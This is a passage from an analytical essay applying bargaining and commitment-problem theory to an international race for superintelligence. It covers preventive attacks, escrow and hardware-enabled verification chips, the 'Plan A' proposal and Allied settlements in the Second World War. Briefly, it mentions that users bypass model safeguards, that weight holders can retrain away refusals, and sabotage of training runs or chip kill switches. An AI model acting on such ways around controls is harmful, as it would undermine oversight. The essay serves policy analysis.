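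*A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson's companion paper, uses the same framework to explain why some countries swing between democracy and dictatorship. During an economic crisis, the rich have little to lose from a coup, and the poor would like to prevent one by promising years of low taxes. But the poor will have no reason to keep taxes low once the economy recovers, so the rich take power while they can. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, cited the commitment problem as a reason harmful institutions persist.

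A temporary advantage can lead to rigid policy instead of violence. Powell's 2004 article describes Rui de Figueiredo's work on political parties that expect to hold office rarely. Such a party would prefer flexible policies if it could trust its opponents to leave them alone. Because it can't, it fixes its policies in rigid agencies and procedures while in office, even though everyone would be better off without this rigidity. An administration that controlled a powerful AI system and expected to lose the next election could have a similar reason to build in its own preferences before it left.

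The leader in an AI race still depends on its engineers, its allies and the foreign firms that supply parts of its chips. Any of them can disrupt its work today, but they may lose that leverage if the leader automates research or learns to make the parts itself. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests that a group with temporary leverage should use it to get a share in later decisions, as the British reformers did, rather than settle for a promise of future payments.

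### When the expected loser attacks the leading project

The coming shift in power could be extreme for the likely loser of an AI race. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, no other country could then hold it to its treaties. Delaney argues that rivals would find the arrival of superintelligence quite acceptable if its owner could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone. Without that guarantee, they have a self-interested reason to attack first.

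A reader who had studied the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, mostly because nuclear forces would be so hard to defeat reliably. The earlier example can show how much this disagreement matters. Suppose the leader will either gain a decisive advantage next period and take everything, or gain nothing and leave the odds even. The table shows how likely the decisive advantage has to be before the rival prefers to attack, depending on how much the rival would lose by attacking.

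| Cost of attacking | Attacks if the chance exceeds: leader hands over the whole prize in the meantime | Attacks if the chance exceeds: rival keeps half in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 44% | 17% |
| 4 | never attacks | 44% |

If the cost of attacking is low and the leader is as generous as possible, a rival who shared Delaney's estimate would attack, but one who shared the reader's would not. If the leader offers nothing extra, which is closer to what deferral means in practice, even a 10 per cent chance is enough to prompt an attack when the cost is 1 or 2. These figures come from a simple example and are not forecasts, but they suggest that what the leader offers before the race ends can matter about as much as how decisive its lead would be.

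In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard attacks as the normal response to a bid for dominance. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so they would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. They hope the threat will deter anyone from seeking dominance. As precedents, they mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so both cases also show leaders accepting a large shift in power.

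Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much less worried in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The formula gives a possible reason for this second finding. A leader whose rivals are about to catch up is a declining state. If its chance of winning falls from 0.9 today to 0.5 next year, the shift is the same 0.4 as before, but the leader already expects to win most of the prize, so its rivals have little left to offer it. A fall of only 0.022 would be enough for war, compared with 0.067 for a state with even odds. The kind of temporary lead Anthropic wants would therefore give its holder a reason to use force before the lead ran out, and a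 leader that has put off deciding when to use force has no rule against doing so.

Leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Anyone who advises governments therefore faces an awkward choice. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND's research on preventive attack, asked whether it is better to convince policymakers that AI will transform the world or to say little and hope the machines bring stability when they arrive. The collection's contributors disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress, so a faster and more open race might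 be safer. Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners.

Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive than attacking. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. The third approach requires the leader to offer something during the race, so waiting until the race is won rules it out.

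Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats to attack AI projects are believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike, because no obvious line separates a worrying system from a decisive one. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would offer anyone complete dominance. He recommends that both governments formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes and make those programmes hard to attack. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion.

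He expects many small steps, as in the eight-step version of the example, in which peace holds. But several well-informed people expect AI to speed up its own development, which would compress those steps. The formula also treats an attack as final, whereas a raid on a data centre might delay the leader by only a few months. The rival would then face the same decline again and might have to attack repeatedly. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) made a related criticism in *The Armed Peace*, that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem.

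Open war over an AI project therefore looks unlikely while both sides have working nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, because a government would risk less and could deny it. James Fearon doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the side that might lose the race has less to fear and a way to resist.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

States and companies keep many promises that nobody enforces, because they expect to deal with each other again. Powell's 2004 article shows that when circumstances stay the same and the parties care enough about the future, the threat of losing later cooperation can support an efficient agreement. His condition for conflict requires a shift in power, so it never holds in that setting. When relative power is changing fast, the party about to become strong has less and less to fear from the other's retaliation.

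Fearon gave the extreme example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to share the town, tit-for-tat can't protect them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Acemoglu and Robinson found a milder problem in their model of the rich and the poor. When each group could respond to the other's past conduct, the rich elite could make believable promises in more cases, but it still had to give up power if crises were rare enough.

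Repeated dealings should therefore help most if the AI lead is temporary or partial, as the American lead in satellites was. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need its partners.

A winner might still care about its reputation with allies or its own citizens, because it may want their cooperation for other reasons. Reputation can also make a fight more likely. Fearon noted that a small state may choose a losing war to show others that it is hard to subjugate, and gave Finland and the Chechens as examples. A middle power could resist an AI leader for the same reason, even if it expected to lose.

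### Opposition at home

Disagreement within a state can make peace easier or harder to keep. Voters may refuse to support an attack on a rival's data centres, and courts or legislators may hold their own government to what it promised abroad. But Powell described a case in which a country goes to war because rival factions inside it cannot trust each other to share the benefits of peace, though a single ruler would not have gone to war. An AI company and a government that had not settled which of them would control the finished system could be in a similar position.

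Domestic opposition can hold a winner to its promise only if it keeps its power after the victory. A legislature that could cut off funding or dismiss a president during the race might afterwards lose that power to whoever controls the AI system. Its agreement with the executive would then fail for the same reason as an agreement with a foreign rival.

### Winners who want little

The formula assumes that the rising state takes everything it can, but a country made enormously rich by superintelligence might not. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of diminishing returns suggests that a winner with two-thirds of the world's resources may gain little from the last third. Even a weak wish to be fair or well regarded could then lead it to share.

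The loser still has to believe this before the race ends. Suppose a generous winner would leave it half the prize for ever and a greedy one would leave it nothing. With the numbers above, and if the loser holds the whole prize for the first year, it should wait only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the winner will be generous. Every leader has reason to claim that it will be generous, so the loser learns very little from the claim alone.

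A winner with modest aims may also want what the loser values most. A government that cares only about its own safety might leave a defeated rival its wealth and political system but insist on removing its nuclear weapons and controlling its computing power. The limits on dangerous technology in Aschenbrenner's late offer are demands of this kind. The winner would see them as a precaution, but the loser would be giving up its last means of making the winner keep its word.

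### Signing early is not enough

An early treaty has the same problem, since the winner could break it as easily as a late one. But when states bargain early, the shift has not happened yet and can still be limited. Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. In the first example, a rising state that held its gain to 0.06 instead of 0.4 could get as much as 6 from a peaceful division, compared with 4 from war. Great powers sometimes did something like this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains.

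For AI, this could mean slowing down, sharing access to the most capable systems, or letting a rival keep the means to resist. The rival would have to be able to verify these steps, which is harder with software than with territory. The leader would also have to take them before its lead becomes decisive, while the rival can still punish it for refusing.

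## Ways to make a winner's promise hold

Before a race ends, either contestant might lose, so both have reason to promise the loser something. Afterwards, the winner would rather keep everything, and will honor the promise only if breaking it is too difficult or would leave the winner worse off.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

The preference for a guaranteed share over a gamble on everything, which MacAskill and Moorhouse described, also supports a pact between two rivals with equal chances of winning. Suppose again that the benefit of resources grows with their square root, so that having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0, and that the winner would otherwise take everything. Without a pact, each side can expect 0.50. If they agree beforehand that the loser will get 20 per cent, each can expect

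0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.67

Both would gladly sign the pact. But after the race, the winner's payoff is 1 if it breaks the pact and only √0.8, or about 0.89, if it keeps it. Breaking the pact gains it about 0.11, so it will keep the pact only if it expects a penalty larger than that. If it expected only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to exceed 0.21. In resources, a certain penalty would have to take more than a fifth of everything the winner had, and a fifth is the share it had promised to hand over.

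A smaller promise is much easier to keep:

| Loser's share | Value to each side beforehand, at even odds | Winner's gain from breaking the pact | A leader would sign if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.005 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.025 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.106 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.293 | 71% |

A 5 per cent share brings nearly half the benefit of an equal split, with less than a tenth of the temptation to cheat. A promise only to let the loser survive as an independent country may resemble the top rows of the table, since the winner would give up little to protect what the loser values most.

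The temptation to break the pact also depends on how soon the winner has enough resources. If the benefit of resources grew with their fourth root, breaking the 20 per cent pact would raise the winner's benefit by only 0.05. If it grew in direct proportion to resources, the gain would be 0.20, and neither side would have had any reason to sign. A government that wants to make its people rich and healthy is probably closer to the first case, but one that wants to outrank every other country may never have enough.

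Timing matters, as the last column of the table shows. Even before anyone has won, a leader that comes to think it has a 95 per cent chance of winning will refuse terms it would have welcomed at even odds. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. They also suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that several governments would control something the winner needs and could penalise it.

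### What a leader could offer on its own

The leader might also try to reassure its rivals without a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but fear of one might lead rivals to start a war to prevent it. The restraint they describe is therefore meant to protect the United States, and they claim only that it deserves comparison with other ways of avoiding that war.

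They see two main difficulties. The first is the power shift. A sum of money that would be a serious loss today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The second is the type shift, meaning that the leader's aims may change. Game theorists call a state's hidden preferences its type and usually assume they stay fixed, but elections replace officials, and even the same officials may want more once they can get it.

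A promise is usually more believable if it costs something. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's division of such costs into four kinds:

| Cost | When the leader pays | Example | Effect on a winner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Deters it if the damage is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | None |
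| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running that base for years | None |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | A deposit with a third party | Deters it if the deposit is large enough |

An appendix to their paper proves these results with a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first chooses how large a loss, m, to accept. The rival then decides whether to attack, and each side loses c in a war. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader would gain V from crushing the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival would lose more by being crushed than by fighting.

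Let c be 3 and V be 10, and suppose the leader tries to prove its good intentions by burning money. A restrained leader would burn up to 3 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would burn up to 13, because it would avoid the war and then gain 10 from crushing the rival. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

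With tied hands, the leader loses m only if it crushes the rival. If m is at least 10, even an aggressive leader has no reason to do so. The rival still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Patell and Guest prove that peace on these terms is stable only if m is at least V, and they find the same condition for deposits. A promise can reveal the leader's type only in the odd case where an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than hold a decisive advantage without using it, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up.

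The game assumes that somebody can impose m on a state that dominates the world. Reputation alone probably won't be enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments punish each other mostly through later dealings, which the winner might not need. Patell and Guest think the winner would still lose something by breaking its promise, because ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than being an admired and prosperous country.

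They also calculate how much a change of aims matters. If a restrained government has probability p of turning aggressive, the rival will wait only if p is no more than the harm from war divided by the harm from being crushed. If being crushed is ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when p is above 10 per cent. They conclude that this can undo even a promise with tied hands. But they assume that a newly aggressive government would use its advantage, and in their own model a penalty of V would deter that government too. A change of aims therefore matters most when rivals rely on the character of the people in office, or when the new leaders want domination more than anyone expected when setting the penalty.

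### Deposits and domestic checks

A deposit, or escrow, would give the rival a stronger guarantee than the leader's reputation. The United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. But if the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep many American AI chips permanently in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

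The deposit would still have to be large enough, which in the square-root example means worth more to the winner than the share it promised the loser. A winner that could build new chips quickly would care less about losing the old ones. The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as famous historical artefacts. It might still take the assets back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the assets.

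Congress could take some steps without any new technology. Several past bills tried to give it more say over the use of force, but Patell and Guest point out that an AI-enabled first strike could easily fall outside the bills' wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The law on covert action has a similar gap. A president who gives Congress no advance notice must inform it "in a timely fashion", and the two branches have long disputed what that means.

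Closing these gaps would make it harder for one person to use a decisive advantage on impulse, and it would help even if foreign governments ignored it. But it would do little against a president whose control of the AI system had made Congress powerless. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also alarm rivals, who might infer that such weapons were close.

### Why a rival's doubts help

Everything so far assumes a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. A real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether Washington would want to use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes much more feasible then, because the promise only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

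Suppose again that being crushed is ten times as bad as war, so the rival attacks if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of being crushed. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 10 per cent. If it instead sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it if it is, the overall chance of an American advantage is 30 per cent, and the chance of misuse only has to be below 33 per cent. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs the promise to last only that long.

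These doubts will not last if the leader really is pulling ahead. A promise that was enough when a decisive lead looked unlikely may be too weak once the leader's systems have shown what they can do. That is also when the rival has the least time left to act. A leader relying on restraint would therefore have to strengthen its guarantees as its lead grew, and a leader that boasted that it would soon dominate would need stronger ones from the start.

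### Removing the means to break the promise

The strongest promise would be one the winner could not break. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step taken in advance to make a feared action very difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower another country, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose. A model specification, in which a developer sets out how a model should behave, could require the model to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already pledged to do in the UN Charter. The AI would then help enforce the Charter.

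There are serious obstacles:

- **Control.** Users have often got models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.
- **Verification.** Rivals would have to know that the systems they can see have the promised limits and that no other powerful systems exist. The second claim is especially hard to prove.
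- **Other inventions.** An AI system could contribute to ordinary research that later produced a weapon, and the weapon would work without the AI.
- **Successors.** A system with the limits could help to build one without them. Developers might train each generation to refuse such work, but they would then find it hard to correct their own mistakes, and someone else could use the same method to lock in much worse principles.

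The guarantee could also apply to weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A state would have to prove that most of its arsenal worked this way, and the weapons would need sensors that neither side could fool. Patell and Guest think limits based on location would be more practical, because a missile's computer can work out where the missile is far more easily than who started a war. Governments already fit nuclear weapons with electronic locks that stop individuals from firing them without authorisation. But a foreclosure guarantee would have to bind the government, which can open those locks.

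Another option is to punish a first strike automatically, such as by cutting power to the attacker's military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked a little like this. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic switch would need to be far more reliable, because a forged signal could disarm a country that had not attacked.

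Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much control today, and they are not sure it should. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find workable ways to check many kinds of AI agreement, but they expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Large data centres are a more promising place to start.

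### Sharing technology so that the laggard can resume the race

An agreement can also rely on the weaker side's ability to retaliate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The pact is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons with civilian nuclear technology.

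In this model, each state decides in every period whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that harms the two states, or both. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The pact is self-enforcing, meaning that each state prefers to keep it at every stage without an outside enforcer.

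A bigger lead does not always make a deal easier. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up or accept a deal. If they bring larger benefits, even a laggard with no hope of winning may keep researching, and a deal may then require a gap that is neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the two sides could agree only when the laggard was exactly two discoveries behind. When it was one behind, it preferred to try to overtake the leader, and when it was three or more behind, the leader preferred to stop sharing.

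High stakes can make this kind of deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refused to share, whatever the size of the gap, because it had less to fear from losing.

They also tested what happens if the leader pays the laggard in money. The laggard then falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without provoking a serious challenge. A laggard that foresees this will restart the race before then. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning, repeated, can undo the deal from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard remains able to mount a serious challenge. But money works better in some other cases, and a deal based on it can hold when discoveries come slowly.

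Cheating makes agreement harder but not always impossible. Stafford and Trager tried one version in which the laggard could do secret research and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries. Some agreements held in each version, even though one side could not monitor the other.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries without them objected to a permanent division between those that had them and those that did not. The superpowers had reason to listen, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within ten years. The final treaty of 1968 guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. Its effects are harder to judge, because some studies find that countries receiving civilian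 help are more likely to seek weapons, while one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

The pact only partly solves the problem of making a winner's promise hold. Stafford and Trager's game ends when someone reaches transformative AI, and under the pact the leader always gets there first. Until then the laggard can threaten to resume the race, but afterwards it has no moves left and bears the cost of losing. The pact could therefore make the race safer and spread its early benefits, but the laggard would still need other protection against a winner with a decisive advantage.

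### Chips that verify or enforce an agreement

The laggard might keep its leverage longer if it had some control over the leader's hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is a good target for agreements because training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of chips, governments can restrict who gets them, and they are usually housed in large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

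*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small security processor to each advanced AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove facts about the chip's work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the rest. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule.

They distinguish two promises that such chips might support. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but rules out threats to other countries' security, for instance by banning weapons that would defeat their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee prevents any side from getting too far ahead. Leaders would much prefer to give the first, but laggards have reason to insist on the second while they still have leverage. If someone later invents an unforeseen weapon that the sovereignty guarantee doesn't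 cover, the laggards may by then be too weak to object.

One way to preserve the balance is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could withhold a digital licence that the other's chips need to run. The laggard could threaten to withhold the licence unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. This would work somewhat like the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe, but it would not require bombing a data centre.

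AI might also help check promises that inspectors could never check alone. To verify that a country is not inventing any new way to defeat nuclear deterrents, outsiders would have to monitor its entire research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this seemingly impossible task might become more feasible if AI systems running on these chips did most of the research. They regard this as very difficult and potentially quite intrusive.

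The chips could enforce an agreement in two ways. With verification alone, they would reveal a violation, and the other side would then leave the agreement. With built-in rules, they would not run forbidden work, and changing the rules would require digital signatures from all the major parties. Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable in most cases, because a state that secretly found a way around built-in rules could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still blocked. Built-in rules would be better if a violation lasting only hours could produce a decisive advantage, which they thought implausible in 2025.

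Their model of cheating gives an equal, lasting agreement a value of 1. Losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If U is the value of winning, k the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to cheat would win, each side keeps the agreement when

U × (1 − k) × w < 1

If U is 1.5 and k is 10 per cent, cheating benefits a state only if it would have at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. Quick detection helps deter cheating because it keeps w close to one half.

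A state that is already far ahead may never join the agreement. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, U at 1.5 and k at 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the laggard offered it better than equal terms.

In the model, losing to a rival is no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it probably is. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to about 68 per cent. Believable promises of restraint could therefore give the likely loser less reason to attack, but might also make both sides a little more willing to risk a race.

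This technology is at an early stage. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the more ambitious devices might take several years to develop, which could be too long. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites corrections from experts, describes a simpler system that governments could add to existing data centres. The engineering firm Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the subject, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips.

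### Pausing without an enforcer

Two states might not need any of this equipment if each were frightened enough of losing control of superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing to make development safe. The chance of a catastrophe that harms both states is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Nobody monitors the states or punishes cheating.

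If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when the cost of catastrophe, C, is high enough:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

The value of a safe victory is 1, and C is measured on the same scale. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. The rival's chance of winning if both pause is q. A higher σ means more technological uncertainty, so a lead in capability predicts the winner less reliably.

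When W is 1, σ is 0.2 and the states are evenly matched, both race if C is below 0.76. If C is between 0.76 and about 2.2, each state pauses or races according to what it expects the other to do, so the result depends on trust. Above that range, each pauses whatever the other does.

The result changes if one state is far ahead. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause will pause even if C is zero, because racing would put at risk a victory it already expects. The laggard will race unless C is at least 2.1, since racing is its best chance of catching up. In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, a large lead makes the leader refuse the agreement.

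The two models differ because each uses a different definition of cooperation. Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves a balance of power. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one state still wins after both pause, and the loser gets nothing when W is 1. Their moratorium is closer to a slow, safe race than to a settlement, so it is not evidence that a winner would keep a promise to the loser.

It does show that such a promise could make the race safer. If the loser could count on half the value of winning, W would be 0.5, and two evenly matched states would each pause in response to the other's pause even if C were zero. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a model with repeated moves, more states or different beliefs about the danger could give different results. They read opinion polls, expert warnings and new safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control,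 but that fear may not change what a government does when it thinks it is about to lose.

### Plan A

*AI 2040* combines several of these ideas in one proposal, Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict that governments will adopt. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. The plan is meant to keep a tiny group of people, or one person, from having several ways to take over the world, even if the superintelligence is well-behaved.

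In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, governments would first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs. After long negotiations, training would resume under rules that require the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two powers would control the supply of chips. The few companies that design or make chips would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would inspect the data centres.

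Kokotajlo and his co-authors are optimistic about verification. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The equipment to monitor it would initially cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. They say a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This argument is more convincing once research has resumed than during the pause, when the open projects would not be advancing. The summary by hardlyworking1 warns that the risk of somebody secretly developing superintelligence grows with the length of the pause.

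If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computing capacity, so a side that cheated would lose much of what it hoped to race with. Publishing the research also makes it hard for anyone to build a long lead while the deal lasts. In terms of Aarne and Petrie's model, both measures are meant to keep w, the chance that a side that cheated would win, close to what it was when the deal began. They would work best if the two sides were roughly equal at that point, because destroying the new chips would leave any earlier advantage in place.

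In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that making data centres easy to destroy could encourage attacks. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Data centres held as hostages would not survive one, so a government might seize or destroy them during a crisis or false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia, where the two powers might put the hostage data centres, as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests.

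A hasty attack would be less of a danger if each side could still destroy the other's computers after losing its own, because each could then wait for proof that the deal had broken down. But both sides' switches would have to keep working against an opponent with increasingly capable AI. A government with a large enough secret lead might learn to disable its rival's switch before the rival could use it, so Plan A has to prevent such a lead as well as punish it.

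## Allied settlements in the Second World War: early agreements and postponed ones

Nobody has yet won a race to superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from wars and weapons programmes in which leaders argued over whether to settle a question before or after victory. The most useful cases are the questions the Allies settled or postponed in the Second World War, the constitutional questions that governments put off during wars in Ireland, India, Italy and Spain, and the early decisions about the atomic bomb. In all of them, people recorded why they decided or waited, and enough time has passed to see the results. These cases can show mechanisms, such as how an advancing army takes a choice away from a government that had postponed it, but not how often postponement fails, because historians pay more attention to the postponed questions that turned out badly. Leaders may also settle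 the easy questions first, and the hard ones might have gone badly whenever anyone took them up. Comparing decisions within a single war reduces this problem a little, because the leaders and the enemy were the same.

### What the Allies settled before victory

In July 1944, a few weeks after the Normandy landings, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire. They agreed to create the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to countries short of foreign currency and help keep exchange rates steady, and the World Bank, which would finance reconstruction and development.

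The United States held most of the world's monetary gold and got most of what it wanted. John Maynard Keynes, Britain's negotiator, had proposed a much larger fund that would also put pressure on countries with persistent trade surpluses, which at the time meant the United States. His American counterpart, Harry Dexter White, wanted a smaller one that would limit how much the United States might have to lend, and the final version was much closer to White's. But Britain could have stayed out and kept its own currency area and its preferential trade with the empire, both of which the United States wanted to open up. The agreement therefore gave members several years to remove their currency restrictions. It also let them discriminate against a surplus country's currency if the fund ran short of it.

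The Bretton Woods institutions still exist, but the United States, their strongest member, did not keep to every term. When Britain needed an American loan in 1945, the United States made it promise to let people exchange pounds freely for dollars within about a year of receiving the money, much sooner than the Bretton Woods agreement required. Britain did so in July 1947, lost reserves rapidly and stopped after five weeks. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, an obligation on which the system of exchange rates depended. The Soviet Union had signed the conference's final document but never joined the institutions.

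The plan for the United Nations came out of talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. The Pittsburgh Press' *'Big Four' Nations Reveal Plan for League to Ensure Peace* (1944) reported that one question "still must be solved": whether a great power could veto action when it was the accused aggressor. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin mostly settled this at Yalta in February 1945. A great power would have to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it could veto any use of force against itself. Fifty countries signed the Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, seven weeks after Germany surrendered and while Japan was still fighting.

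Roosevelt had domestic reasons to hurry. After the First World War, the US Senate had twice voted against joining the League of Nations. This time it approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2 before the war ended. Acting early protected the agreement against a change in American aims, the "type shift" that Patell and Guest worry about.

The great powers could keep the Charter easily because the veto exempted them from its enforcement. Smaller countries objected to the veto at San Francisco, and the great powers told them there would be no organisation without it. The Charter is good evidence that rivals can build a lasting institution before victory, but weak evidence that they will accept one that restrains the winner.

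An attempt at real restraint had already failed. A 1943 draft declaration, published by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department, would have barred the great powers from using their forces in other countries except for agreed purposes and "after joint consultation and agreement". The version they issued in Moscow that October required consultation but not agreement.

### Why Roosevelt wanted to postpone the rest

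Roosevelt had served in Woodrow Wilson's government and remembered what happened to promises made during the First World War. In the secret Treaty of London of April 1915, Britain, France and Russia offered Italy the South Tyrol, Trieste, Istria and part of Dalmatia, and Italy joined the war a month later. Other secret agreements promised Constantinople to Russia and divided much of the Ottoman Empire's Arab territory between Britain and France. The Bolsheviks published the texts in late 1917.

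Wilson had not joined these bargains, and he refused to honour Italy's claim to Dalmatia at the Paris peace conference in 1919. The Italian prime minister walked out. Italy still got much of what its allies had promised, but nationalists complained of a "mutilated victory", and Mussolini exploited the grievance. Italy's bargaining position was poor because it had already fought the war and could no longer threaten to stay out of it.

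In July 1941, five months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt asked Churchill to state publicly that Britain had promised nobody any territory. He had heard rumours that Britain was making deals with the governments of occupied countries. In his telegram, the *Message from Welles to Winant* (1941), he recalled the "serious trouble" of 1919 over promises to Italy and others, and said that such promises pleased some immigrant groups in America and set others arguing.

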